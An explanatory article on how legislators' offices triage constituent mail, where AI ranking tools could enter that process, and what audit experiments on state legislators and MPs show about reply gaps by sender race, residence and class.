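# Whose constituent letters get read when AI ranks a legislator's inbox

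## How a legislator's mail is sorted and where AI comes in

Constituent correspondence consists of the letters, emails and web-form messages that people send to the legislators who represent them, and usually includes phone calls. Some people want a legislator to vote a certain way, while others want help with a late benefit or a lost passport application. Legislators see little of this correspondence themselves. Their staff open it, sort it, answer what they can and pass on a fraction to the legislator. In the past few years, some offices have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. The tools are mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can classify, score, summarise or draft messages.

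Triage means sorting incoming mail by type and urgency to decide who handles it, how soon, and whether it gets a reply. Ranking means ordering messages by priority, so staff may never closely read the ones at the bottom. An office with plenty of staff could triage without ranking, since every message would eventually get attention, but few offices are that well staffed.

Field experiments have found that some senders get fewer replies than others who send the same message. An AI system that sorts the inbox could preserve, widen or narrow that gap. The outcome depends a good deal on the steps a message goes through before anyone replies.

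### The path of one email

Much of an office's mail is either casework or policy mail. Casework means helping a constituent with a government agency or service, such as with a benefit, visa or tax problem. *Casework in a Congressional Office* (Petersen and Eckman, 2023) defines it more broadly, as whatever members of Congress do for constituents who request assistance. Policy letters state or ask for a view on legislation or an issue. Many are campaign emails, which large numbers of people send using an organisation's template.

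Suppose a woman emails her representative in the US House to say that her disability payments stopped in April, that nobody at the Social Security Administration answers the phone, and that the representative should vote against a bill to cut the agency's staff. Her email is both casework and a policy letter.

A constituent's message goes into a correspondence database, which logs emails automatically. What happens next varies by office. In *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy gathered the first systematic data on the process from staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014, and quotes one representative as saying "there are 435 different ways it's done." Still, most offices take roughly the same steps in roughly the same order.

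An intern or staff assistant looks for a home address, which The Fulcrum explains can confirm that the sender lives in the district. Many offices screen out people who don't. Next, staff separate the mass emails organized by advocacy groups. In the House, these arrive through a dedicated system called Communicating with Congress, and staff can answer near-identical messages as a batch.

Junior staff then label the message, usually interns, staff assistants or legislative correspondents (the aides who draft replies to policy mail). Abernathy found that 89 percent of offices tagged the issue but only 65 percent noted which side the writer took. The labels are short. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which reports a survey of staff in 26 offices, gives the example "Pro/Con H.R. X" (H.R. is the prefix for a House bill).

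The label also determines where the email goes, so the woman's message could be misrouted. If the intern focuses on the missing payments, it goes to a caseworker, usually in the district office. If the intern focuses on the bill and types "Social Security, con", it goes to the legislative correspondent and is added to a tally. Even experienced staff find it hard to separate casework from opinion or policy. In February 2025, when new executive orders were prompting many of the requests, Meeker asked readers of *Liaisons Leaving?*, a newsletter for caseworkers, how they were making that distinction.

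According to Georgetown Law's *Renovate or Rebuild?*, her problem qualifies as casework only if it concerns a federal agency and she lives in the district. She must also send in her documents and sign a form that lets the office investigate. The caseworker then takes the problem up with the agency. Congressional staff can't force the agency to hurry or to decide in her favour, but they can press it to consider her case.

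Her email is about policy, so it needs only an answer. The legislative correspondent looks for a letter the office has already approved on the subject and, if there is one, sends it after a light check. If not, the correspondent drafts one, a legislative assistant who covers the issue may edit it, and the legislative director and chief of staff usually approve it.

Constituent mail reaches the legislator as a mail report, typically weekly, and only about half of offices send the report to the member. Of the offices in Abernathy's survey, 49 percent listed only the top issues by volume, 34 percent listed every issue, and 17 percent listed none. Only nine offices said they broke opinion down into for and against. The woman's message may therefore reach her representative only as part of the count beside "Social Security", or not at all.

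The evidence that this affects policy is mixed. In *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, Abernathy (2015) found no apparent relation between how an office handled its mail and how accurately the representative judged district opinion, or how closely the representative's votes followed it. However, offices that used the information in their mail had their own proposals advance further through Congress.

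### Reading is not answering

People who ask whether anyone read their letter are usually asking several questions at once. Staff can tally a message without taking in more than its subject. The Fulcrum describes an office that took 200 calls a day during the 2017 fight over the Affordable Care Act, where the one intern answering the phones could only record callers as for or against. Staff can also answer a message they have barely read by matching its label to a stock letter, or read it closely and mention it to a colleague but never reply. A constituent with a casework problem can get a prompt, courteous answer without getting any help.

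Even before the recent strain, many constituents got no reply. In a survey reported by Roll Call (2008), 91 percent of people who contacted Congress wanted a response, and about two-thirds got one to their latest message. Almost half of those who got a response thought it missed their question or was too partisan. In testimony from about 2019, the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, put the average open rate for emailed replies at under 40 percent, based on a small and preliminary sample.

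### How much mail there is

The figure in current use is that Congress receives more than 81 million communications a year, but the support for it is weak. It appears in Noveck's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, written testimony for a House hearing in December 2025, and includes emails, calls, tour requests, feedback on bills and pleas for help. The endnote on that sentence describes call centres in New Jersey, where Noveck is chief AI strategist, and gives no source for the number. At the hearing, Noveck said 81 million "calls", according to the transcript (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026).

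Older counts don't settle how much mail Congress receives. Route Fifty's *Report finds congressional members doing a better job of managing e-mail* (2002) gave about 80 million emails for 2000. *E-mail Me*, an official House history page, uses 2002 statistics to put the House alone at 234,245 emails a day and "more than 88 million" a year, though that daily rate comes to about 85.5 million. Fox News reported an estimate of 200 million emails and letters for 2004, and Roll Call gave 313 million emails for 2006. Around 2019, the Congressional Management Foundation put the House at only 25 to 35 million messages a year. Offices were not reporting a collapse in their mail over that period, so these figures must measure different things. Spam may explain some of the gap, but that is a guess.

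The 2019 estimate is probably the most reliable, because the Foundation drew it from the House's own data and from software vendors, and because it is close to what one member reports. It works out to between 1,100 and 1,550 messages a week for each of the 435 House members. Price, writing as a House member, reports about 1,600 calls, emails and letters a week on policy alone. If the House estimate is right, a total of 81 million would leave roughly half a million messages a year for each senator. That is possible, since some Senate offices receive more than 25,000 pieces a week, but nobody seems to have shown it.

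The share of form emails is also uncertain, with staff estimates ranging from 66 to 90 percent. Advocates cite the lower figure as an average of staffers' estimates, not a count. The upper figure matches the Congressional Management Foundation's statement that associations and nonprofits "facilitated" 75 to 90 percent of messages to the House, but not all of those are form emails, because some people rewrite the template before sending it. If the range is right, an office that gets 1,500 messages a week would have about 150 to 500 that people wrote themselves, and ranking matters most for those.

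The people who write to their legislator are not a cross-section of the district either, and no way of sorting the mail, by hand or by machine, can help those who never write. At the same hearing, the political scientist Michael Neblo said that at best one in five people had contacted their member in the past year, based on a survey of 1,000. In written testimony, Neblo (2025) added that income, race, geographic isolation and limited social connections all affect who takes part.

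### Casework under strain

Casework takes far more time per message than policy mail, and demand for it is growing. In August 2026 the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staffers, published a report drawing on four years of research. The report found caseworkers short of resources and "quietly absorbing costs that properly belong to the executive branch", according to Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026). When people can't get through to an agency, they try their representative instead. Caseworkers said even agency employees called them for help when they couldn't get things done from inside.

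The report's numbers come from an informal 2024 survey. House offices reported weekly averages of 10 to 51 cases opened and 6 to 50 closed, and Senate offices reported 40 to 325 opened and 20 to 220 closed. The survey covers only offices that chose to answer, and true caseloads may be higher, so the ranges are better evidence of how widely offices differ than of a typical caseload. POPVOX also advocates on casework policy. Meeker (2026), testifying for the foundation, asked Congress to fund a casework liaison office at roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a year.

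Other accounts support this, though. Roll Call (2025) described one office that had begun to get through to agencies again after that year's mass layoffs, but then reached only answering machines during the government shutdown. In October 2026, Meeker told Federal News Network that demand for this kind of help was higher than ever (*Citizen reports of problems with government programs can reveal larger issues*, 2026).

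### Where AI can act

A model could take over or assist with most of the steps above. The table shows who does each one by hand and how a mistake would affect the woman with the missing payments.

| Task | Who does it by hand | What a mistake would do to her email |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out campaign mail and non-residents | Interns and staff assistants, with some software | Her line about the bill resembles a template, so she gets the batch reply |
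| Labelling type and topic | Interns, staff assistants and legislative correspondents | It becomes "Social Security, con" and no caseworker sees it |
| Scoring urgency | Whoever opens the mail, by feel | She writes calmly, scores low and waits |
| Summarising | Whoever compiles the mail report | The summary mentions the bill and drops the payments |
| Drafting | Legislative correspondents | She gets a polite letter about the bill |

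Ward's *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), written for the office that runs the House's digital services, described AI as already helping to draft form letters in the House, but treated categorising and sorting email as future applications. A pilot named CaseCompass was by then categorising casework from 14 offices by agency and type of problem, but its purpose was to spot trends, not to set the order in which offices handled cases.

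At the December 2025 hearing, Noveck offered a rule for such tools: use AI "to sort and to organize and not to make decisions". The rule is sensible for a committee reviewing suggested questions for a witness, where staff can look through the whole sorted list. It works less well for a crowded inbox. Suppose 300 individually written messages arrive in a week and staff have time to read only 200 with care. The order they work in then determines which 100 they have no time to read or answer, even though nobody chose to ignore those people. Starting with the newest messages leaves out the oldest 100, and going alphabetically by surname leaves out people whose names come late in the alphabet. If staff follow a model's urgency score, they miss the 100 messages it scored lowest, and the 201st may have scored only slightly below the 200th.

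Offices also rank mail without AI. In 2008, Roll Call described staff who had to "pick and choose what to read". The Congressional Management Foundation's *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics* recommends limiting replies to "frequent fliers", for instance to one a month, and mentions an office that estimated this had cut its responses by 45 percent. The medium matters too, since only 9 percent of the offices in Abernathy's survey entered Facebook messages into their databases. An AI ranking is therefore most fairly compared with the rough and mostly unwritten ranking an office already has.

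AI could also change how far down the pile staff read. The Congressional Management Foundation says correspondence takes up half of the resources in many offices. If drafting tools free some staff time, staff could read more of the mail, and its order would matter less. That depends on offices spending the saved time on mail, and on the pile not growing as AI makes letters easier to write.

### What an audit study can see

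Most of the evidence on unequal treatment comes from audit studies. In these field experiments, researchers send offices matched messages that differ only in the sender's randomly assigned traits, then compare the replies. They signal the traits with sender cues, which are anything in a message that suggests who wrote it, such as a name, dialect, address or stated party. The reply gap is the difference in reply rates between versions, in percentage points. Because offices are assigned versions at random, a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the cue.

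The method is good at showing what causes a gap in replies but poor at showing where in the office the gap arises, because researchers see only what the office sends back. A gap could arise when an intern doubts that the sender lives in the district, when someone labels the letter, or when a staff correspondent with an hour left chooses which letters to answer. An AI tool might replace only one of these steps. Researchers also can't be sure from a reply, or the lack of one, whether anyone read the letter. If an office sent every writer the same automatic thank-you and researchers counted it as a reply, they would find no reply gap, however staff then handled the letters.

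## The DeShawn and Jake experiment on state legislators, 2008

In *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) tested whether state legislators' offices would help a black constituent as readily as a white one. On the first weekend of October 2008, a month before the presidential election, they sent thousands of American state legislators a short email asking how to register to vote. Each email came from one of two invented constituents, DeShawn Jackson or Jake Mueller.

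The researchers chose names that strongly signal race. Almost everyone called DeShawn is black and almost everyone called Jake is white, and in the 2000 census Jackson and Mueller were among the common surnames most closely tied to each group. The emails differed only in the name and one phrase. The writer said the registration deadline was soon, asked whom to call, and asked whether they had to do anything special to vote in future primary elections, where a party's supporters choose its candidates. One version said "Democratic primary elections", another said "Republican primary elections", and a third named no party. Each legislator got one of the six possible emails, chosen at random within groups that shared a state, chamber, party and re-election status, so every version went to a similar mix of legislators.

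The addresses came from official websites in 44 states. About 5 percent of the emails bounced, which left 4,859, and Butler and Broockman counted any reply that arrived by Election Day, 4 November. This measure is crude, since a useless answer counts as much as a helpful one, but it doesn't depend on the researchers' judgement. They deliberately sent the emails the week before several states' registration deadlines, when legislators in the middle of a campaign had a ready excuse for ignoring a stranger's question. One in Alaska apologised to Jake for answering late, explaining that the account had been flooded with messages from around the world about Sarah Palin, the state's governor and that year's Republican candidate for vice-president. The request was easy to answer, and the median reply was about 49 words long.

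### Who got an answer

Offices replied to 2,747 of the emails, or 56.5 percent. The table gives the reply rates for each name. A minus sign means DeShawn got fewer replies, and p is the chance of a gap at least that large if the name made no difference. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by a tenth of a point from the difference between the rates shown.

| Legislators and version of the email | DeShawn | Jake | Reply gap (points) | p |
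|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no party named | 55.3% | 60.5% | −5.1 | 0.04 |
| All, Republican primary | 54.3% | 56.4% | −2.1 | 0.39 |
| All, Democratic primary | 57.3% | 55.3% | +1.9 | 0.43 |
| White Democrats, no party named | 54.3% | 61.2% | −6.8 | 0.07 |
| White Republicans, no party named | 59.3% | 66.9% | −7.6 | 0.04 |
| Minority Democrats, no party named | 45.9% | 29.4% | +16.5 | 0.02 |

The 5.1-point gap is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to about ten points, and it comes from only a third of the experiment. When the email named a party, the gap across all legislators was 0.1 points. Across all six versions of the email, the gap was about 1.8 points, small enough to be chance. Butler and Broockman had reason to keep the versions separate, because they expected Republicans and Democrats to react to a party label in opposite ways. Still, their main result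 concerns emails in which the office had to guess the sender's politics, and later experiments have tested how far it holds elsewhere. Even among Jake's emails, four in ten got no answer.

White Democrats and white Republicans both replied less often to DeShawn than to Jake, by similar margins. The evidence for white Democrats alone is borderline. But when Butler and Broockman pooled both groups and adjusted for differences between their districts, the gap was 7.7 percentage points and very unlikely to be due to chance.

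Minority Democrats favoured DeShawn. They made up about a fifth of the Democrats in the sample, so the opposite gaps largely cancelled out and Democrats as a whole looked close to even-handed. The sample had too few minority Republicans to draw conclusions about them. The 16.5-point figure rests on 183 legislators, and "minority" here covers black, Latino, Asian-American, Arab-American and Native American members. Butler and Broockman conclude that legislators of every racial group favoured their own, but a combined category can't show that for each group. Although white Democrats favoured Jake, they answered 54.3 percent of DeShawn's emails, more than the 45.9 percent that minority Democrats answered.

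Butler and Broockman randomised only the name and the party phrase. Comparisons between groups of legislators are weaker evidence than comparisons between the names, because legislators' race and party weren't randomised, and minority legislators may differ from white ones in their districts, staff or workload. The pattern held after adjustment for district income, population, racial make-up and other factors, which strengthens the evidence but doesn't rule out the influence of unmeasured differences.

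The same caution applies to the other factors associated with a reply. Legislators running for re-election were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to answer. The reply rate was also 3.2 to 3.8 points higher for each additional $10,000 in a district's median household income. If the income pattern is more than coincidence, people in poorer districts wait longer for help regardless of their names, and comparing replies to DeShawn and Jake would not reveal it.

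### Guessing the sender's party

Economists distinguish two reasons why an office might treat DeShawn and Jake differently. Statistical discrimination means treating people according to beliefs about what is typical of their group. Taste-based discrimination comes from prejudice, or a preference for one's own group, that such beliefs don't explain. A Republican office that skips DeShawn's email because most black voters are Democrats is discriminating statistically. If the staff skip it because they would rather not help black people, the discrimination is taste-based.

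Legislators might ignore DeShawn out of electoral calculation or out of contempt. Butler and Broockman call both unfair, but they try to separate them because the remedies differ. For example, if officials neglect poor people because poor people vote less, raising turnout might help, but it would do little about contempt.

Offices had some basis for guessing a sender's party from his name. In Kentucky's voter file, Democrats outnumbered Republicans eight to one among people called DeShawn and two to one among people called Jackson, while Jakes and Muellers split about evenly. Some emails mentioned a party so that offices would not need to guess. If offices were using race only to infer party, Republicans should favour Jake and Democrats should favour DeShawn when the email names no party. The gap should vanish when both senders ask about the Republican primary.

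Offices noticed which party the email named. Republicans were 4.3 percentage points more likely to answer someone asking about a Republican primary than a Democratic one, and Democrats were 5.1 points more likely to answer someone asking about a Democratic primary. If guesses about party fully explained the gap in replies between the two names, naming a party should have closed it. Among Republicans, the gap was 8.1 points with no party named and still 4.8 points with one (p=0.06). The 3.3-point drop suggests that guesses about party account for perhaps 40 percent of the Republican gap, though the drop could be due to chance.

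White Democrats answered DeShawn less often than they answered Jake. Party strategy doesn't easily explain this, since a Democrat thinking only of votes should be glad to hear from DeShawn a month before an election. Butler and Broockman conclude that party strategy explains at most part of the gap, and they lean towards taste as the reason for the rest without claiming to have proved it.

The phrase has a weakness as a test. As Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024) point out in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, an office sees the sender's name in the inbox but learns the party only after opening the email. Suppose ten Republican offices never open DeShawn's email because they assume he is a Democrat, but all ten would have replied had they read that he wanted to vote in the Republican primary. The researchers would count ten missing replies to a Republican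 called DeShawn and conclude that the discrimination had nothing to do with party, even though party was the whole reason for it.

Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos suggest either putting the party in the subject line or writing the email so that nothing indicates race until someone opens it. Their objection makes the cause of the 5.1-point gap less certain, but it doesn't cast doubt on the gap itself.

An office might also infer things other than party, such as guessing, perhaps wrongly, that DeShawn is unlikely to vote. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2021), a review of the economics literature, found that fewer than 7 percent of empirical papers on discrimination allow for mistaken beliefs about groups. Such beliefs can make the two kinds of discrimination hard to tell apart.

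Names also signal class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in five surveys about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents guessed that people with typically black names had less education and lower incomes than people with typically white names. Even when the researchers stated the person's education, respondents placed people with black names lower on the social scale, although the difference shrank for someone with an Ivy League degree.

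Crabtree and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that the people tested in these experiments do not act on such impressions. But Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, ran their own audit of state legislators and found that a name's perceived low status was related to reply rates even among senders of the same race. The difference between DeShawn and Jake is therefore best read as the effect of a name and everything an office infers from it, which may be the effect that matters to someone waiting for an answer.

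### A constituent or a stranger

One of the two researchers later tested a different cue, whether the sender lived in the legislator's district. Broockman (2013) got the idea for *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks' Interests* from an interview with a black state legislator, who cited answering black people from outside the district as proof of caring about them. In November 2010, Broockman emailed all 6,928 state legislators for whom addresses were available. Every email came from a "Tyrone Washington", who had lost his job and wanted to know how to get unemployment benefits. Broockman told a randomly chosen half of the legislators that Tyrone lived in a city in their district, and the rest that he lived in a faraway city in the same state.

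Broockman dropped emails that bounced, legislators who might have seen a colleague's copy, and everyone in Georgia and Indiana, where legislators share staff and a reply could have come from more than one office. That left 5,593. Offices answered 55.5 percent of the emails from inside the district and 28.9 percent of those from outside, a drop of 26.6 points. The drop was 27.5 points among legislators who were not black and 14.7 points among black legislators. Broockman reads the smaller drop as a sign that black legislators help black people partly for its own sake, since someone outside the district can't vote for them.

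Broockman's estimates imply that most of the difference comes from emails sent from inside the district, which black legislators answered less often than other legislators did, at roughly 46 percent against 56. They answered emails from outside the district only slightly more often, at about 32 percent against 29. When Broockman compared legislators from similar districts, the two groups answered their own constituents at similar rates, and the difference in their replies to outsiders was clearer. Every email came from Tyrone, because the country had too few black legislators to split them again between a black and a white sender. The experiment can't show how those legislators would have treated a white sender.

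Saying he lived outside the legislator's district reduced replies to Tyrone about five times as much as the name DeShawn reduced replies in 2008, although the requests and the years differ. Most offices would defend answering fewer letters from outside the district as ordinary practice. But a triage tool that checks addresses will be acting on a far stronger cue than any name, and a constituent whose address it misreads or can't find may drop a long way down the list.

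### Who in the office answered

In both experiments, the emails went to legislators' official addresses, and the researchers could not control who opened them. To see whether this mattered, Butler and Broockman checked whether the gap between DeShawn and Jake was different in more professionalised legislatures, which pay members better, sit for longer and employ more staff. They found no significant relationship, which reassured them that replies from staff had not distorted their results.

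Landgrave and Weller (2020), in *Do More Professionalized Legislatures Discriminate Less?*, came to a different conclusion. Their abstract states that professionalised legislatures discriminate less and that staff are less likely than legislators to discriminate. If that is right, it matters for any office considering letting someone else, or a program, read the mail first. They reused data from the 2008 experiment instead of sending new emails. They took the 1,618 emails that named no party and read almost 3,000 of the replies, which nobody had analysed before, to work out whether a legislator or a staff member had written each one. Landgrave (2021), in *Essays on State Legislative Staffers*, reprints the paper with its tables.

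The tables are less decisive than the abstract. Landgrave and Weller scored each state on the Squire index, which compares a legislature's pay, session length and staffing with those of Congress and runs from 0.027 in New Hampshire to 0.626 in California. The gap between DeShawn and Jake was about 5.4 points in a state with an average score. It was about 3 points smaller in a state one standard deviation higher, with a margin of error running from 1.7 points wider to 7.7 points narrower than in a state with an average score. With an index that depends more on staffing, the change was 4.6 points, and its margin of error barely includes zero.

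Landgrave and Weller put more weight on a comparison between more and less professionalised legislatures. The gap is statistically detectable in the less professionalised legislatures but not in the most professionalised ones. That isn't enough to show that the two kinds of legislature differ, particularly with so few states at the top of the scale. Landgrave and Weller mention further tests of the difference in a footnote but give no figures for them.

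The two papers disagree less than they seem to. They use the same emails, and an estimate of 3 points with that much uncertainty is about as consistent with a useful effect of staffing as with no effect. The null result of 2011 doesn't show that staff make no difference, and the reanalysis is weak evidence that they do. Even a clear relationship would not have isolated the effect of staff, because nobody assigned legislatures their budgets at random and California differs from New Hampshire in many other ways.

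The evidence comparing staff directly with legislators is even weaker. Landgrave and Weller couldn't compare reply rates, because there is no way to tell who ignored an unanswered email, so they compared what the replies said. They reasoned that someone who discriminates would be more likely to warn DeShawn than Jake about voter-identification rules, or about laws that bar some people with felony convictions from voting. To account for the missing replies, they assumed that these would have mentioned neither subject, and that the split between legislators and staff in each state was the same for ignored emails as for answered ones. They acknowledge that both assumptions are strong.

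Landgrave and Weller found no sign that legislators or staff discriminated on identification rules. Legislators raised felony rules in 0.86 percent of emails with DeShawn and 0.34 percent with Jake (p=0.05). For staff, the figures were 0.90 and 0.58 percent (p=0.56). If each group's emails were split about evenly between the names, that is roughly 14 emails against 5 for legislators and 4 against 3 for staff. Staff were slightly more likely than legislators to raise felony rules with DeShawn. The finding that staff discriminate less rests on comparing the gap between DeShawn and Jake in each group, and each gap is only a handful of emails. Landgrave and Weller also note that some of the warnings may have been well meant.

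Their reasons for expecting staff to be fairer are more persuasive than the numbers. Staff who handle constituents all day develop routines and learn that courtesy to everyone protects the legislator's reputation. Some work for nonpartisan agencies that train them. Minority staff are also more likely than others to hold jobs dealing with constituents. Of these, only the routines could carry over easily to software. If an office decides that every question about voter registration gets the same standard answer within two days, the sender's name is unlikely to affect the reply, whether an intern or a program applies the rule. The name is more likely to matter when the first reader must choose which letters to answer, and a program trained on the office's past replies to make that choice could pick up any biases along with the routines.

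Software could also remove one place where a gap could arise. A person scanning an inbox sees "DeShawn Jackson" before deciding whether to open the message, while a program that processes every email in full skips that decision. The staff who work through the sorted list will still see the names unless the office hides them. Hiding them would not remove cues in the body of the letter. In these two experiments, mentioning a party's primary made a difference of 4 or 5 points, and mentioning a home city made a difference of nearly 27.

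## Later experiments on who gets a reply

After 2008, other researchers ran similar experiments with different officials and different sender names, and the direction of their results varied. Butler and Broockman's main estimate had put the reply rate for black senders 5.1 points below the rate for white senders. Einstein and Glick, who wrote to American public housing officials, found it 3.2 points higher for black senders. Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, combined the experiments statistically in a meta-analysis.

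Costa looked for published and unpublished work up to February 2016 and found 41 experiments, 33 of them American and 34 on elected officials. Costa left out a study of Swedish officials, who are required by law to answer everyone. On average, officials answered 53 percent of messages, but the rate in individual experiments ranged from 19 to 79 percent. Nineteen of the experiments also measured the quality of the answers, and in those about 45 percent of messages got a good answer.

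Minority senders got fewer replies. Costa estimates the gap at 9.4 points in the first model and 4.6 in the second, so its size depends on what each model compares.

Both models start from a list of reply rates for 41 "experiments", many of which are single groups of senders within a larger study. Butler and Broockman's study appears twice, at 60 and 55 percent, which match the rates for Jake and DeShawn when the email named no party. The first model compares all the groups of minority senders with the other groups, adjusting for factors such as the type of official, type of request and country. But some researchers wrote only as minority senders, as Broockman did with Tyrone Washington.

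Suppose one study gets replies to 60 percent of its emails from white senders and 55 percent of those from minority senders, a gap of 5 points. A second study uses only minority senders and a harder question, and gets replies to 40 percent of its emails. Averaging the two studies gives reply rates of 60 percent for white senders and 47.5 percent for minority senders, but most of that 12.5-point gap comes from the harder question.

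Costa's second model deals with this by adding a separate term for each study, known as a fixed effect, which absorbs whatever was peculiar to that study. The model then mostly compares minority senders with other senders in the same study. Researchers randomised that comparison, so the second model's 4.6-point drop is a better estimate than the first model's ten-point drop, although Costa's discussion leads with the latter. The ten-point estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to about 19 points. The margin around the 4.6-point estimate is suspiciously narrow. Both models rest on only 31 reply rates, and the second, with a term for every study, fits them almost perfectly, which usually means there is too little data to estimate the margin of error reliably.

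The same caution applies to the breakdown by group. In the United States, Costa found that the reply rate was 14.2 percentage points lower for Latino senders than for white senders, and 7.3 points lower for black senders. Mendez's study of how legislators treat undocumented Latinos is listed with a single reply rate of 30 percent and no white senders for comparison. Including a study like that could make the Latino gap look larger than it is.

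The two models also give different results for policy letters. In the first model, there is practically no difference between requests for a service and messages about policy. Costa emphasizes this result because most researchers had assumed that officials prefer service requests. In the second model, service requests are 25 points ahead. Few studies sent both kinds of message, so neither estimate is very reliable, but the claim that offices treat the two alike is weaker than it sounds.

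### Which ethnic groups get fewer replies

Later papers still cite Costa for the general pattern, but Costa's search ended in early 2016, and newer experiments complicate that pattern. Gell-Redman, Visalvanich and colleagues wrote to American state legislators for *It's all about race* (2018). Rivera-Burgos and Rubio emailed American state legislators in January 2020 for *Responsiveness to Coethnics and Cominorities*. Late that year, Schakel, Baumann and colleagues ran one experiment in three European parliaments for *How political and social constituent traits affect the responsiveness of legislators* (2024).

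| | Gell-Redman and colleagues | Rivera-Burgos and Rubio | Schakel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Legislators in 42 US states | Legislators in 49 US states | German, Dutch and British MPs |
| Emails | 4,963 | 5,911 | 2,171 |
| Signal of ethnicity | One name for each of four groups | Three names for each of three groups, plus a statement in the email for black and Latino senders | Names typical of the majority or of a minority |
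| Sender's party | Not stated | Same as the legislator's | Same as the legislator's, or not stated |
| Request | Information, or help with a public body | Internships, campaign work or getting involved in politics | Plans for dealing with COVID-19 |
| Replies | 36.2% | About 36.5% | 43.3% |

Gell-Redman and colleagues wanted to know whether legislators neglect immigrants because many of them can't vote or because they are outsiders. Their emails varied the sender's name, what he said about his birthplace, and whether he said he voted. Offices answered 41.8 percent of emails from the white name, 39.4 percent from the black name, 34.7 percent from the Hispanic name and 32.6 percent from the Asian name. After adjustment, the black, Hispanic and Asian names trailed the white name by 3, 7 and 9 points. The gap for the black name could be due to chance (p=0.095), but the gaps for the Hispanic and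 Asian names almost certainly aren't.

The other cues mostly did not have the predicted effects. The sender got no fewer replies when he admitted that he didn't vote. He got fewer when he said he was born abroad, but also when he said he was born in the US. Gell-Redman and colleagues suspect the wording discouraged offices from replying for some unrelated reason. That seems right, since few people mention their birthplace when requesting a copy of the state budget.

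Nearly all of the gap in replies to the Hispanic sender came from Republican offices, while offices of both parties answered the Asian sender less often. Gell-Redman and colleagues suggest that Republicans take a Hispanic name as a sign of a Democratic voter, and that neither party knows how to interpret an Asian name. They propose testing this by stating the sender's party.

In Rivera-Burgos and Rubio's experiment, every sender claimed to support the legislator's own party. White legislators still answered Latino senders about 4 percentage points less often than white senders. The gap was clear among white Republicans and too small to detect among other white legislators, but the difference between those two results could be due to chance. Guesses about the sender's party therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, but, as in 2008, offices saw the sender's name before they could read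 the party.

On average, black and white senders did about equally well, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the 2008 experiment. Rivera-Burgos and Rubio point to research suggesting that people show more racial bias when race is hinted at than when it is stated, and their emails stated it. The shared party may also have mattered, since the overall gap between DeShawn and Jake disappeared when the email named a party. Another possibility is that legislators changed over the twelve years. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Gell-Redman and colleagues also found only a small and uncertain black-white gap, so the recent evidence on American state legislators is stronger for a Latino gap, of roughly 4 to 7 points, than for a black-white one.

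Earlier studies had also found that legislators favour senders of their own ethnicity. Costa called this the only consistent influence on racial bias. In 2020, black legislators treated the three groups much alike. Latino legislators seemed to favour Latino senders, but there were only 264 Latino legislators, too few to be sure.

The make-up of the district may matter more than researchers once thought. Three of the four studies Costa reviewed on this question found no link between the size of the local minority population and the gap, but Rivera-Burgos and Rubio did find one. The Latino gap was concentrated in districts with few Latinos, and white legislators with an above-average share of Latino constituents showed little sign of it. Those legislators may have been courting votes, or they may simply have known more Latino people.

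Evidence that legal oversight narrows the gap is mixed. White, Nathan and Faller found that local election officials' bias against Latino senders was 7.5 points smaller in places covered by the strictest rules of the Voting Rights Act, a federal law against racial discrimination in voting. Those places also tended to have more Latino residents, which could explain the difference instead. Butler found no such difference among state legislators.

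Groups that get fewer replies may also be losing on policy. *Doubling Down* (Mendez and Grose, 2018), an experiment in 28 American legislative chambers, found that legislators who supported laws likely to fall hardest on minorities were also less responsive to minority constituents on non-policy matters. Political scientists had commonly assumed that people who lose on legislation can still count on their representative for ordinary help.

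Schakel and colleagues wrote twice to members of the German, Dutch and British national parliaments, at least two weeks apart, and found no detectable overall difference in how members responded to senders with ethnic majority and minority names. They scored each response from 0 to 4, with one point each for replying, replying faster than the median, writing more than the median, and answering the question. Right-wing legislators favoured majority names in an exploratory analysis, but the experiment was too small to settle whether the effect was real.

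The British results are missing many responses. The emails gave no home address, and 321 MPs, about half the House of Commons, responded at least once by asking for one without otherwise answering. Schakel and colleagues dropped those responses because they could not tell whether an answer would have followed. Another 161 MPs withdrew their data after learning of the experiment. Schakel and colleagues estimated how far the missing responses could have distorted the result, and the effect of ethnicity stayed close to zero.

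### Class, religion and gender

The same emails introduced the sender as either a lawyer or a cleaner, with the rest of the message unchanged. Lawyers scored 0.13 points higher on the four-point scale. This effect is small, equivalent to about 6 percentage points in the chance of a reply, but not trivial, since the average score was only about 1. The gap was largest in Britain, at 0.32 points, followed by Germany, at 0.17. Dutch MPs, who are in effect elected from a single national district, showed no sign of preferring lawyers.

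These estimates are fragile. When Schakel and colleagues allowed for legislators in the same country behaving alike, the class effect fell just short of statistical significance. The effect also depends on whether the British MPs who asked for an address would have gone on to answer. It is strong if all of them would have, but no longer significant if none would have.

An earlier British experiment, Habel and Birch's *A Field Experiment on the Effects of Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Status* (2019), had somewhat similar results. It found that MPs were highly responsive and helpful overall, but with some biases. Ethnicity on its own made little difference. According to Schakel and colleagues, working-class senders from ethnic minorities fared particularly badly. They looked for the same pattern in their own data and didn't find it.

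One review, citing work by Butler and by Carnes and Holbein (2019), reports that American research has found no clear class bias. Carnes and Holbein's 2015 working paper, which Costa's meta-analysis includes, tested casework requests in North Carolina. It would be odd if class mattered in Britain and Germany but not in the United States, where money counts for so much in politics. There is too little evidence on either side to rule out that the difference comes from how the studies were designed.

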